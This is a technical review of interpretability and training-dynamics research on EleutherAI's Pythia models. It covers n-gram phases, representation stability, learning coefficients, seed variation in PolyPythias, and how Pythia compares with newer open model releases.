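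Researchers generated two kinds of artificial text. One matched the Pile only in its token frequencies, so it is a random jumble. The other matched only in the frequencies of its adjacent token pairs, so each token plausibly follows the one before, but the whole makes no sense. A model that has learned only token frequencies should predict the jumble well. Once it has learned grammar, it should do worse, because it will predict grammatical text and the jumble isn't grammatical.

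The models' losses followed this pattern. On both kinds of text, loss reached a low point between steps 64 and 256, earlier for single tokens than for pairs, and then rose until about step 1,000. After that it fell again, at least in the larger models. Belrose and colleagues attribute the second fall to in-context learning, in which the model uses the earlier part of a sequence to identify the kind of text. The 12B model's loss did become lower at later positions in the sequence, slightly by step 1,000 for single tokens and clearly after step 8,000 for both kinds, but they describe this evidence as correlational. The curves varied very little between random seeds.

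In *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025) compared the log-probabilities that models gave to about 78,000 words in natural sentences with n-gram log-probabilities for n from 1 to 5. Their 1,418 checkpoints came from Pythia, from GPT-2 models trained on another corpus, and from new training runs of Pythia's architecture and two non-transformer architectures, Mamba and RWKV. In every family, the correlation between the two sets of log-probabilities peaked first for single words, then for pairs, then for longer sequences. As it rose for longer sequences, it fell for shorter ones, most of all in larger models.

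Word frequency, n-gram probability and similarity in meaning between a word and its context together explained up to 98% of the variance in the models' log-probabilities. This doesn't mean that the models rely mostly on n-gram counts, because the three predictors correlate with one another and the remaining few percent could include much of what makes a good model useful.

Chang and Bergen (2025), in *Bigram Subnetworks*, looked for the weights responsible for bigram predictions, which depend only on the current token, in GPT-2 and in Pythia models up to 1B. They froze each model and trained a mask that set most of its weights to zero, so that the rest would reproduce bigram predictions as closely as possible. About 10 million weights outside the embeddings were enough at every size. In Pythia 1B, predictions made with 0.17% of the non-embedding weights had a correlation of 0.959 with the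 bigram model's, compared with 0.632 for the full model.

The largest share of the selected weights was in the feed-forward part of the first layer, where much of the conversion from information about the current token to a prediction of the next seems to happen. Removing the subnetwork severely damaged the full model, so the finished model still depends on it.

This method calls for some caution because choosing which weights to keep is itself a kind of training. Chang and Bergen found bigram subnetworks even in models with random weights, although these matched bigram predictions less closely, and they too were concentrated in the first layer. The subnetworks' location is therefore weaker evidence of learning than the damage caused by removing them.

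The three studies find the same order but differ on when models learn word pairs (bigrams). Loss on artificial bigram text is lowest between steps 64 and 256. In Pythia 1B, the subnetwork matches bigram predictions best near step 4,000, more than 2,000 steps after the full model does. What a model has learned about word pairs can apparently keep improving after it stops dominating the model's output.

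It is also unclear whether the models prefer simple patterns or common ones. A pair of words occurs at least as often as any longer phrase that contains it, so a model usually has more chances to learn the pair. Biderman and colleagues say frequency may be the real cause. Researchers could distinguish the two explanations by using artificial languages in which some long patterns are more common than short ones.

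### How soon a whole network settles

Other measures describe the state of a whole network. Diehl Martinez, Lesci and Buttery (2024), in *Tending Towards Stability*, compared the activations of each layer, the numbers it produces as it processes text, with those of the same layer at the end of training. They used centred kernel alignment, or CKA:

CKA = ‖AᵀB‖² ÷ (‖AᵀA‖ × ‖BᵀB‖)

A contains the activations at the earlier checkpoint and B those at the last one, with one row per token and each column's mean subtracted. The double bars mean the square root of the sum of all squared entries. If each layer produced only one number per token, CKA would be the squared correlation between the two sets of numbers. CKA ranges from 0 to 1. Rotating or rescaling the whole set of activations does not change it, so it compares how tokens relate to one another rather than the values of single neurons.

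After 20% of training, the average CKA in the 2.8B model was about 0.8 for the feed-forward parts and 0.7 for attention, compared with about 0.5 in the 70M and 160M models. The larger models also approached their final state more smoothly. At every size the early layers settled first, and in the smallest models the later layers settled only towards the end of training. This is consistent with the 160M model switching attention heads late in training.

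Diehl Martinez and colleagues link the difference to effective rank, a measure of how many directions a weight matrix makes real use of. They break the matrix down into directions, each with a strength called a singular value, and divide every strength by the total to get shares p:

effective rank = exp(−Σ p × ln p)

The effective rank is 4 when four directions have equal strength, and about 1.2 when one direction has 97% of the total strength and the other three have 1% each. The researchers divided the effective rank by the number of available dimensions to compare models of different widths. This proportion stabilized early in larger models but kept falling in smaller ones. Attention layers that used more of their dimensions also tended to settle sooner. For feed-forward weights, this link was clear only in the 70M model.

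The small models may therefore settle late because their later layers make poor use of their few dimensions. But the evidence is correlational, as the researchers say, and the learning rate could also explain the delay. The 70M model's peak rate is more than six times that of the 2.8B model, so its weights may keep changing for longer. Training a small model at several learning rates would help separate the two explanations.

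Some small models also get worse late in training, and the distribution of their weights changes at about the same time. In *The Garden of Forking Paths*, Nicolini, Staiano and colleagues (2024) tracked the output embeddings, which produce the token scores. These weights first spread out gradually around zero, then split into a positive group and a negative group near step 80,000 in the 70M model and step 105,000 in the 160M model.

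Nicolini and colleagues interpret the split as a sign that the weights have stopped changing much, and suggest that developers could stop training there to save energy. But the 160M model's LAMBADA accuracy fell late in training, in a period that includes the split, which casts doubt on that interpretation. The split could be a symptom of deterioration, in which case stopping there would be too late.

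### The local learning coefficient

Singular learning theory, developed by Sumio Watanabe, describes a model by the shape of the loss around its current weights. Networks usually have degenerate directions, in which the weights can move without changing the loss. The theory treats a solution with more of this freedom as simpler.

The learning coefficient, λ, puts a number on this. Take all the weight settings whose loss is within a small amount ε of the minimum, and let V(ε) be the volume they fill. Leaving aside a logarithmic factor, this volume shrinks as:

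V(ε) ∝ ε^λ

Suppose a model has two weights, a and b. If its loss is a² + b², both weights matter, and the settings with loss below ε form a disc of area πε, so the coefficient λ is 1. If its loss is a², b has no effect, and those settings form a strip with a width proportional to √ε, so λ is 0.5. When ε shrinks by a factor of 100, the disc's area also shrinks by a factor of 100, but the strip's shrinks only by a factor of 10. A lower λ thus means that more of the nearby settings work almost as well.

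*The Local Learning Coefficient* (2023) applies the idea to the neighbourhood of a single solution, so researchers can use it at each checkpoint. They cannot measure the volume directly in millions of dimensions, so they sample weights near the checkpoint and estimate the coefficient from how much the loss rises.

The theory has a firm basis in Bayesian statistics. *Patterning* (2026) explains that when several solutions have equal loss, Bayesian inference favours the simplest, as measured by the coefficient. The theory's application to language models is less certain. Ordinary training follows gradients and does not perform Bayesian inference, and *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* (2024) defends the accuracy of estimates of the coefficient only for deep linear networks, which are much simpler than transformers.

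The local learning coefficient seems to track development in small models. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2024) trained its own transformers and used changes in the coefficient to divide training into stages. Most of the stages coincided with recognizable changes in the models' internal structure and behaviour.

*Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026) reports a weaker result from a test on Pythia. It studies how the 1B model matches brackets, for instance by closing "( [" with "] )". The researchers identified a five-stage circuit by intervening on the model. At all 154 checkpoints, they then measured how sensitive the model's predictions were to small changes in the weights of each of 144 components. This sensitivity is the main part of the learning-coefficient estimate.

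Changes in a component's sensitivity between neighbouring checkpoints had a median correlation of 0.51 with changes in its causal effect on bracket matching. Most of this correlation came from a trend shared by the whole model, so sensitivity was a poor guide to which components were joining the bracket-matching circuit. Two related measures distinguished between components, but one of them did not track the growth of components already in the circuit. A researcher could use these geometric measures to choose checkpoints for closer study, but would still need interventions to find the circuit.

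### Following features across checkpoints

Features are intermediate in scale between single heads and the whole network. They are directions in a model's activations that seem to correspond to concepts such as plural nouns. Researchers often find them with a sparse autoencoder, a small extra network that learns to rebuild a model's activations from a long list of features, only a few of which are active at a time.

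If researchers train a separate autoencoder at each checkpoint, they get a separate list of features each time, with nothing to show that feature 12 at step 1,000 corresponds to feature 12 at step 2,000. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) instead uses a crosscoder, which learns one list of features for several checkpoints at once. Each checkpoint has its own weights for converting activations into features and back. Training minimizes the average error in reconstructing the activations across all the checkpoints, with a penalty for activating many features.

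The researchers judge when a feature is present by comparing how strongly it contributes to rebuilding the activations at each checkpoint. If its strength is 0.2 at an early checkpoint and 1.8 at a late one, the late checkpoint's share of the total is 0.9, and the feature belongs mainly to the later model. A share near 0.5 means both checkpoints have the feature.

*Learning to Read Out* (2026), which tracks the output embeddings of Pythia 160M during training, shows why a shared dictionary of features matters. An autoencoder trained on the final checkpoint described that checkpoint well but failed on early ones. Researchers relying on it might have wrongly concluded that the early model had no organized features, when the autoencoder's dictionary didn't include them. Autoencoders trained separately at 32 checkpoints did better at each one but needed many more active features. Dictionaries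 shared across checkpoints described both early and late ones with few active features, but required many extra parameters.

Even a shared feature may not be something the model uses. Sparse autoencoders can produce plausible features from networks with random weights, as Biderman and colleagues point out, and two autoencoders trained on the same model can learn different ones. Researchers should therefore run a crosscoder on step 0 as a control and check that removing a feature changes the model's behaviour.

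### Can a training path be summarized or forecast?

Two studies from 2026 treat training as the movement of one long list of weights, without separating the model into components. In *Mode Dynamics*, Honarvar (2026) divided the training path of Pythia 70M into modes, fixed patterns in which many weights move together. The study's 51 checkpoints give 50 updates and so at most 50 modes. The 20 modes with the largest effect on the output reproduced the change in the model's logits on new text with an R² of 0.967, where 1 is a perfect match.

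Yet this reconstruction never agreed with the real model on the most likely next token. R² counts all 50,304 logits equally, but the prediction depends only on which one is highest, so small errors near the top can change it. Agreement rose to 64% with 101 checkpoints, 80 of 100 modes and a more accurate calculation, and to 97% with the complete updates. A compact summary of the path can therefore describe the overall change without reproducing what the model would write.

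The modes also come from the completed path, so an engineer cannot use them to predict what will happen next. Wang, Tang and Qi (2026), in *Measuring Structured Predictability in Neural Training Dynamics*, tested how well recent movement predicts future movement in the 70M, 160M and 410M models. They used the previous five intervals between checkpoints to predict the next five, which span 5,000 steps.

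Changes in the large weight matrices, which contain most of the parameters, were mostly unpredictable. In the 70M model, a weight that had just increased was soon slightly more likely to decrease than to keep increasing. Changes in biases and normalization weights, a tiny part of the model, were more predictable. Across the models studied, which included image classifiers, about 6% of measurements on groups of weights within the large matrices also showed clear structure, but the predictable groups kept changing.

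These results apply at the spacing of the public checkpoints, which are 1,000 steps apart. The optimizer's running average of gradients covers only tens of steps, so weights could be quite predictable over 10 steps and still look random over 1,000. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their measurements depend on the spacing.

### Does a mechanism appear suddenly?

Several of these studies describe sudden changes, nearly all in the same part of training, where the public checkpoints are sparse.

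| Checkpoint | Tokens so far | Tokens since previous checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Step 256 | 0.54 billion | 0.27 billion |
| Step 512 | 1.07 billion | 0.54 billion |
| Step 1,000 | 2.10 billion | 1.02 billion |
| Step 2,000 | 4.19 billion | 2.10 billion |
| Step 3,000 | 6.29 billion | 2.10 billion |

In the larger models, copying starts to improve after step 512 and levels off by step 2,000. There is only one checkpoint between those steps, so the change could have taken 50 steps or well over 1,000. The data put an upper limit on how long it took, but they can't show that it was abrupt.

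The scale of the time axis also affects how sudden a change looks. On a linear axis, the first 2,000 of the 143,000 training steps take up 1.4% of the graph's width, so almost any change during them looks like a vertical jump. On a logarithmic axis, steps 512 to 2,000 take up about as much width as steps 36,000 to 143,000, and the same change looks like a slope.

The way a task is scored can also make steady improvement look sudden. Suppose a model's probability for each of three repeated nouns rises evenly from 0.3 to 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. Its chance of producing all three rises from 0.03 to 0.13, 0.34 and 0.73, with the largest gain at the end. Converting logits into probabilities has a similar effect. If the logit difference between "are" and "is" rises steadily from −4 to 4, the share of probability going to "are" climbs from 2% to 98%, with most of the rise in the middle. Two of the four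 circuit tasks use probabilities. The repeat loss change is a continuous measure, however, so all-or-nothing scoring does not explain the rapid improvement in copying.

Biderman and colleagues cite work in which a smooth overall loss curve hid sudden gains in particular skills, which became visible only when the researchers separated the text by type. Sparse checkpoints can also hide events. A rerun of the 160M model with more frequent checkpoints revealed a low point on the indirect-object task at step 2,850, which falls between two public checkpoints.

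More such reruns would settle much of this, and small ones take little compute. Based on the GPU-hours used for the full runs, training the 160M model for its first 2,000 steps would take about 14 GPU-hours, and the 12B model about 1,000. Reruns that start at step 0 also don't need saved optimizer states. Researchers could save a checkpoint every 10 steps and measure both the heads and the copying.

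### From timing to cause

Even with a checkpoint at every step, timing alone would not show that one change caused another. Many things change in Pythia around step 1,000, and any of them could coincide with a new ability without causing it. Models move beyond word pairs, induction heads form, copying improves, and the learning rate peaks at about step 1,430.

Belrose and colleagues tested whether the end of the learning-rate warm-up causes the rise and fall in loss on artificial text. They retrained the 14M and 70M models with a warm-up of 14,300 steps, ten times the usual length. The loss curves did not change shape in any consistent way, so the end of the warm-up is probably not the cause. The researchers did not report whether induction heads still formed at the same time.

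Besides tracking when the heads appeared, Tigges and colleagues disrupted heads at a given checkpoint and showed that the model was using them for the task at that point. They conclude that the heads are responsible for the emergence of the ability, which is plausible because the heads appear during or just before the improvement. But a model that relies on a head at step 5,000 could still have learned the task without it. The 160M model later replaced its name mover with little loss of performance, which shows that a model can sometimes do without a particular head.

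The strongest test of whether a mechanism produces an ability is to change when the mechanism forms and see whether the ability then appears at a different time. Biderman and colleagues describe a study in which Angelica Chen and others found that internal syntactic structure appeared suddenly in a language model, shortly before its grammar improved. By changing when the structure appeared, they could confirm that it led to the improvement.

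Honarvar ran a related experiment on small transformers that learned only to continue repeated patterns. After a complete run, he retrained each model from the same starting weights but kept the weights from moving along the most influential mode. This reduced accuracy on new examples at step 7,000 from 96% to 30%. Blocking modes with similar movement but less effect on the output left accuracy between 86% and 89%. The most influential mode therefore mattered for learning the task within 7,000 steps, but it is a pattern spread across all the weights, not an identified induction head.

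None of these studies has intervened in this way on Pythia itself. A researcher could restart the 160M model from step 0, penalize attention to tokens that follow an earlier copy of the current one, and lift the penalty at step 5,000. If copying improved only after that, while the model still learned word pairs at the usual time, the case that induction heads cause copying would be much stronger. If copying improved at the usual time despite the penalty, the model would have learned to copy through another mechanism.

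## Whether one training run is representative

Most findings about Pythia come from a single training run for each model size and corpus. If EleutherAI had used different starting weights and shuffled the Pile differently, a particular attention head might have formed in another layer, or an ability might have appeared at another training step. Researchers cannot tell from one run which results are typical of a 160M model trained on the Pile and which depend on the random seed.

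Biderman and colleagues knew in 2023 that a single training run might not be representative. Other groups had already released repeated runs, including 25 of the older language model BERT, but doing the same for Pythia would have cost an estimated $10 million, which was too expensive. Most of that cost comes from the larger models. Going by the original GPU-hours, nine more runs each of the 70M, 160M and 410M models would take about 36,700 GPU-hours, half as many as one run of the 12B model.

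### Fifty runs of the small models

EleutherAI's *PolyPythias* (2025) added nine new training runs at each of five sizes (14M, 31M, 70M, 160M and 410M), bringing the total to ten seeds per size. The new runs used the standard Pile and saved the usual 154 checkpoints each, or 6,930 in all.

A new seed changes the starting weights and the order of the text. It also changes which documents share a sequence, because the software shuffles documents before cutting them into sequences. Each run stops before the end of the standard Pile, so different seeds probably also leave out different documents.

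The researchers tested the models' accuracy on eight benchmarks. On four of them, every model did about as well as guessing, so only the other four are much use for judging stability. On those, accuracy was similar across seeds of the same size, apart from two 410M runs. In the four smaller sizes, accuracy fell between steps 10,000 and 100,000, most in the smallest models. The decline seen in some of the original small models is therefore not specific to one seed.

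**Individual answers.** Two models can have the same score and still get different questions right. To measure this, the researchers compared each run's answers with those of the original run using Cohen's κ, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

κ was about 0.7 near step 1,000, fell to about 0.5 by step 10,000 and stayed there. The researchers suspect that the early peak arose because all the models at first chose the same wrong answers. If two models would agree on 25% of questions by chance, a κ of 0.5 means that they agree on 62.5%. Two finished runs can therefore disagree on more than a third of the questions while their scores are almost equal. A claim that the 410M model can answer a particular question needs more than one run behind it, even if a claim about its average score does not.

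Gender-bias scores vary widely between seeds. The researchers attribute this to small benchmarks and poor test items rather than to real differences in bias. Their explanation is plausible, since the CrowS-Pairs gender score also fluctuates within a single run.

The researchers trained probes for seven properties, including part of speech, sentiment and topic. A probe is a small classifier that tries to predict a property of a word or text from the model's internal representation of it. The probes began to improve near step 1,000, and most had levelled off by step 10,000. The results were similar across seeds, and the curves for different model sizes had average correlations of 0.94 to 0.99. The researchers conclude that small models are a good guide to larger ones, but curves that rise and then level off like this would correlate strongly anyway. The representations also changed at a rate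 that roughly followed the learning-rate schedule, which may explain some of the shared timing.

**Training phases.** The last analysis used 14 summary statistics of the weights, such as their average size and variance. A hidden Markov model, a statistical method for dividing a sequence into stages, sorted each run's checkpoints into five. The table gives the average step, in thousands, at which runs moved to the next stage, and the spread across seeds.

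| Size | To stage 2 | To stage 3 | To stage 4 | To stage 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14M | 5 ± 0.7 | 38 ± 3.5 | 72 ± 2.2 | 108 ± 2.7 |
| 31M | 7 ± 0.7 | 42 ± 2.6 | 69 ± 2.1 | 104 ± 2.0 |
| 70M | 6 ± 0.6 | 28 ± 3.1 | 58 ± 3.3 | 94 ± 2.5 |
| 160M | 2 ± 0 | 18 ± 0.8 | 61 ± 1.5 | 100 ± 1.6 |
| 410M, without two outliers | 18 ± 22.6 | 35 ± 24.1 | 73 ± 20.9 | 114 ± 4.9 |

Up to 160M, runs with different seeds changed stage within a few thousand steps of one another. This is good evidence that their weights develop along similar paths, but weaker evidence for distinct phases, because a method set to find five stages can divide even a smooth path into five. The 410M runs were much less regular, even with the outliers excluded. Since 410M is the largest size with repeated runs, it would be risky to assume that the 1B to 12B models are as regular as the smallest ones.

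### The two outlier runs

Seeds 3 and 4 of the 410M model had sudden spikes in their training loss and finished with unusually low accuracy. They were the only two of the 50 runs that met the researchers' test for an outlier, a final accuracy more than two standard deviations from the average for the model's size. *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings* (2025) also identifies these two seeds as unusual, using a measure based on how much two models differ in the probabilities they assign to text.

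The stages looked abnormal well before the accuracy scores did. Both runs entered the third stage too early, never reached the fourth, and jumped to the fifth before falling back to earlier ones. During the jump, the singular values of their weight matrices became more spread out. The spread then collapsed, and accuracy dropped sharply.

These signs are much easier to see afterwards than during the run. The researchers needed at least 120,000 of the 143,000 steps to predict final accuracy reliably. Stopping a failing 410M run at that point would save only 16% of its compute, or about 400 GPU-hours.

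Even the predictions from complete runs are weaker evidence than they appear. The number of checkpoints in each stage predicted the final accuracy of the 410M runs with an R² of 0.99. But with only ten runs and five counts that add up to a fixed total, random numbers would give an average R² of about 0.44. The R² values for the 70M model (0.41) and the 160M model (0.03) are no better than this average, and the two outliers probably account for much of the 0.99.

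It is also hard to say how common such failures are. Two failures in ten 410M runs are compatible with a true rate from about 3% to 56%, and none of the 40 smaller runs failed this way. EleutherAI did not repeat any size above 410M, so a researcher who finds something odd in the 6.9B model has no second run to compare it with.

### Starting weights or data order

The 45 new runs changed the starting weights and the data order together, so they cannot show which of the two caused a difference. EleutherAI released six more 160M runs to separate the two effects. According to EleutherAI's documentation page *pythia-160m-seed1*, three vary only the data order and three vary only the starting weights.

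The second set was faulty. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) found in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* that the three models did not really have different starting weights. If they also share a data order, as EleutherAI intended, they are nearly three copies of the same run. Their results would be similar on almost any measure, and a researcher could easily mistake that for evidence that starting weights don't matter.

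This affects at least one study, *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (Nishida, Kiyomaru and colleagues, 2026), which estimated which training texts move a model's weights towards their final values. Literary texts did so more early in training, and texts about science and technology did so more later. The pattern was broadly consistent across 18 runs, but three of these were the faulty ones, so the study's separate test of starting weights is unreliable. Six other runs in the study, three at 160M and three at 410M, varied the starting weights and the data order together and provide better evidence.

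Tang and colleagues trained two new 160M models with different starting weights but the same data order, plus a copy of the original for comparison. They used these and the sound EleutherAI runs to study subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a preference from seemingly unrelated data. They trained a "teacher" model to favour an animal, had it generate lists of numbers, and trained a "student" model on the lists. They trained control students on numbers from a model without the preference. The table shows how often a student favoured the animal more than every control did, and the median rise in the animal's probability among those students.

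| What teacher and student share | Students above every control | Median rise, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 97% | 35.3 |
| Starting weights, not data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Data order, not starting weights | 16% | 1.9 |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 |

For this effect, sharing starting weights seems to matter more than sharing a data order. The comparison is rough because it includes only two models with new starting weights. When students learned from the teacher's probabilities instead of its numbers, pairs from the same model had no consistent advantage. The result also doesn't show whether starting weights determine other things, such as which attention head comes to perform a task.

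At the two smallest sizes, the corpus can differ as well. In EleutherAI's list of the PolyPythias models, the 14M and 31M models listed in the original run's place are both labelled as deduplicated. EleutherAI's page for the 14M model confirms that it was trained only on the deduplicated Pile, whereas the nine new seeds used the standard Pile. Comparing that model with the new seeds therefore changes both the corpus and the seed. If the PolyPythias study used these two models, the problem would be worst for its measure of agreement, which compares every seed with the original run. Comparisons among the nine new seeds avoid this problem.

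### The same ability in different heads

In *Start Making Sense(s)*, Rivière and Trott (2025) studied how models handle words with more than one meaning. For example, "lamb" means food in "She liked the marinated lamb" and an animal in "She liked the friendly lamb". They measured how much a model's representation of "lamb" differed between two such sentences, and how well these differences matched people's ratings of how related the two meanings were. They also looked for attention heads that linked "lamb" to the word that settles its meaning.

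In all nine new 14M seeds, the match with human ratings improved sharply at similar checkpoints, and attention to the informative word changed most between steps 1,000 and 2,000. But the head that attended most to that word was in layer 3 in about half of the seeds and in layer 4 in the others. A researcher who studied only one seed could have reported the right timing but a layer that was wrong for about half of the runs.

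The seeds differed in both starting weights and data order, although Rivière and Trott say that only the starting weights changed. Either difference could have determined the layer in which the heads appeared. Rivière and Trott tested the heads' causal role only in the original 14M and 410M runs. When they disabled two heads in layer 3 of the 14M model, it matched human ratings less closely. The heads with the strongest attention in the other seeds may play the same role, but this hasn't been tested.

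Trott's *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) reports similar timing for a simpler behaviour, attention to the previous token. This attention began to change near step 1,000 in every 14M seed, whichever of several stories the model was given. As with the circuit tasks, the checkpoints are widely spaced, so the seeds may agree less closely than they appear to.

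Runs can also differ in how many heads they use. *The price of knowing how a network computes* (2026) compares all ten 160M seeds on the indirect-object task from the circuit studies. Every seed was between 91% and 99% accurate. The researchers then looked for the smallest set of heads that carried the answer on at least 90% of the prompts:

| Heads needed | Number of seeds |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 |
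| 3 | 3 |
| 5 (smallest set found) | 1 |

Some of these differences could come from the cut-off, since a pair of heads that succeeds on 89% of prompts counts as a failure. But the cut-off cannot explain why the best single head carried the answer on 99.4% of prompts in one seed and only 23.6% in another. The two models have nearly the same scores, but only the first could fairly be described as doing the task with one head.

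Within a single run, a circuit's main steps similarly persist while individual heads change roles. Across seeds, the evidence covers accuracy, timing and the number of heads, but it does not yet show that models trained from different seeds all identify the indirect object by the same steps.

### Which claims need more runs

The safest claims to make from one run are broad ones about small models, such as their average accuracy or the order in which basic abilities appear. Claims about the layer, the number of heads or the answer to a single question need several seeds. Claims about timing fall between the two. Early changes happened at similar steps in every seed, but Tang and colleagues found that the 160M runs differed in when preferences began to pass strongly through lists of numbers, which happens much later in training.

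Small effects are also easy to confuse with seed variation. Suppose a benchmark score varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 1 point. Two runs that are identical except for the seed will then differ by more than 2.8 points about one time in twenty. If a study trains only one model on each of two corpora, a 2-point gap between them is little evidence that the corpus made the difference. Experiments that branch from a shared checkpoint, like the one with altered pronouns, avoid much of this noise, but their results might not hold for another seed. Repeating that experiment on ten 410M seeds would take about 1,800 GPU-hours, less than one full run of that size.

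*Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026), a study of larger models outside the Pythia suite, shows that a single run can be representative on one measure but not another. It tests whether a model with 3 billion parameters benefits from brief training on artificial strings before training on ordinary text. Across three seeds, average benchmark scores without the extra training varied by only 0.5 points, and the gain from it was always between 1.7 and 1.9 points. On a grammar benchmark, the effect ranged from −0.3 to +0.9 points, so a single run could have suggested that the extra training helped or that it hurt. Three seeds are too few to reveal rare failures like the two 410M outliers.

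How much seed variation matters also depends on the question. In their 2026 position paper, Biderman and colleagues point out that researchers who study a phenomenon across seeds implicitly treat the details of each run as noise. That is reasonable for a theory of how training works. But someone who wants to know why one model gave a particular answer needs those details, and has to study that model to find them.

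## Questions about frontier models that the suite cannot answer

The companies that build most frontier models, the most capable models of their time, rarely publish the training text or intermediate checkpoints, so outsiders can't trace how such a model acquired a habit or a skill. Researchers often study Pythia instead. But Pythia can't answer some questions about frontier models, because even its 12B model is small and lightly trained by current standards, fails most tests of reasoning, and received no training beyond pretraining. Later open releases have narrowed each of these gaps, although none offers everything Pythia does.

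### Scale

At the usual estimate of 6 operations per parameter per token, the 12B model's training compute comes to:

6 × 11.85 billion × 299.9 billion ≈ 2.1 × 10²² operations

Few companies publish the training compute of their best models. Meta reported about 3.8 × 10²⁵ floating-point operations for its largest Llama 3.1 model in 2024, roughly 1,800 times as much as the largest Pythia model. The research group Epoch AI estimated about 5 × 10²⁶ for xAI's Grok 4 in 2025, about 23,000 times as much as the largest Pythia model. That estimate rests on indirect evidence, and newer models may well have used more.

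Training the 12B model took about 168 times as much compute as training the 70M model. Measured in powers of ten, the compute gap between the 12B model and Grok 4 is about twice as large, so extending a trend from Pythia's eight sizes to a model like Grok 4 means extrapolating far beyond the data.

Several later projects have published larger or longer runs, along with the training data or the means to rebuild it. LLM360, a project for fully open language models, released Amber and Crystal in 2023, with about 7 billion parameters each, and later a 65-billion-parameter model called K2. Two Swiss universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre released Apertus in September 2025, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. In November 2025 the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) released the Olmo 3 family, whose models have up to 32 billion parameters. *Olmo 3* describes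 this as a release of the whole "model flow", which lets researchers trace the finished model back to its training data. Ai2 updated the family to version 3.1 that December.

The newest release is also the most like Pythia. Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro*, published on November 30, 2026, describes five models with 275 million to 2.7 billion parameters as an attempt to bring Pythia's approach to a newer generation.

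The table applies the same compute formula to the largest Pythia, Amber, Olmo 3, Apertus and Olmicro models. The token count for Olmo 3 comes from *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026).

| Release | Largest model (parameters) | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | Approximate compute | Public post-trained versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 12 billion | 0.3 trillion | 25 | 2.1 × 10²² | No |
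| Amber | 7 billion | 1.3 trillion | 190 | 5 × 10²² | Yes |
| Olmo 3 | 32 billion | 5.9 trillion | 180 | 1.1 × 10²⁴ | Yes |
| Apertus | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 210 | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | Yes |
| Olmicro | 2.7 billion | 5.3 trillion | 1,950 | 8.5 × 10²² | No |

Apertus took about 300 times as much compute to train as Pythia 12B, and Grok 4 took an estimated 80 times or so as much as Apertus. On a logarithmic scale, Apertus is therefore more than halfway from Pythia 12B to Grok 4. The largest Olmicro model has less than a quarter of Pythia 12B's parameters but took four times the compute.

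These models don't extend Pythia's series of sizes. *Learning to Read Out*, the study of output embeddings, used the earlier OLMo 2 as a second test case and notes that OLMo 2 differs from Pythia in architecture, tokenizer, data, optimizer and schedule. If OLMo 2 13B behaves differently from Pythia 12B, any of these differences could be the reason.

Pythia is also hard to replace for studying the start of training. *Learning to Read Out* required many checkpoints around step 1,000 and explains why other releases were unsuitable. Olmo 3 has no checkpoint between step 0 and step 1,000 of its first stage. An OLMo model from April 2024 has fewer early checkpoints than OLMo 2. Amber numbers its 360 checkpoints from 0 to 359 without giving the training step, and Crystal's checkpoints come in separate phases that need special loading code. Olmicro has 1,707 checkpoints across its five sizes, far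 more per model than Pythia, but Ai2 saved them at intervals of 1,000 steps or more, so they can't show when a change occurred within the first 1,000 steps.

### How much text for each parameter

Every Pythia model trained on about 300 billion tokens, so the smaller models received far more text relative to their size. The 70M model received more than 4,200 tokens per parameter, compared with about 25 for the 12B model.

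The 12B model's ratio of training tokens to parameters was reasonable when EleutherAI chose it. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind had found in 2022 that about 20 tokens per parameter gave the lowest loss for a fixed amount of compute. Developers now often train well past that point, because a small model trained for longer is cheaper to run than a large one of similar quality.

Pythia's smaller models were therefore trained on more tokens per parameter than its larger ones. The 160M model, for example, gets worse at predicting the last words of passages late in training, while the 12B model does not. This could be because the 160M model is smaller or because it was trained on many more tokens per parameter. Training the 12B model on as many tokens per parameter as the 70M model would take about 50 trillion tokens and, at the original speed, 12 million GPU-hours.

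The opposite comparison would take far less compute, but it needs new, short runs. The public 70M run passed 25 tokens per parameter near step 850, when its learning rate was still rising. Training each of the five sizes from 70M to 1.4B on 25 tokens per parameter would take about 1,400 GPU-hours in total, based on the figures Biderman and colleagues published for the full runs.

Olmicro instead varies the amount of text and keeps the ratio of tokens to parameters nearly constant. Ai2 pretrained the smallest model on 423 billion tokens (about 1,500 per parameter) and the largest on 5.07 trillion (about 1,900 per parameter). No suite can hold both the amount of text and the ratio constant while model size changes. But if an effect of size appears in both Pythia and Olmicro, neither the amount of text nor the ratio can easily explain it.

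The amount of training may affect a model's mechanisms as well as its performance. In their 2026 position paper, Biderman and colleagues cite evidence that models rely less on induction heads for a task once they have stored the task in their weights, and that learning from the prompt can be limited to an early stage of training. A model the size of Pythia 12B trained on a hundred times as much text might therefore rely less on induction heads than Pythia 12B does.

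Pythia's data also lack some features that are now common. EleutherAI used one mixture of text throughout, whereas Olmicro's training has three stages: pretraining, mid-training on 100 billion curated tokens, and training on another 100 billion to extend the context (the amount of text a model can use at once) to about 64,000 tokens. Pythia's limit is 2,048. In mid-training, as in Pythia's pronoun experiment, developers deliberately change the text late in the run, so Olmicro should be useful for studying such changes. But comparisons across its sizes need care, because mid-training supplies about 16% of the smallest model's tokens and 2% of the largest model's.

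The Pile is almost entirely English. EleutherAI considered a multilingual corpus but rejected it, partly because it could not vouch for the quality of those available and had no comparably broad tests in other languages. Biderman and colleagues now point out that researchers often present findings about English as findings about language models in general, although models trained in the same way seem to learn some languages more easily than others. Researchers can use Apertus, whose training text covers more than 1,000 languages, to check whether findings about English hold for other languages.

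### Abilities the models never acquire

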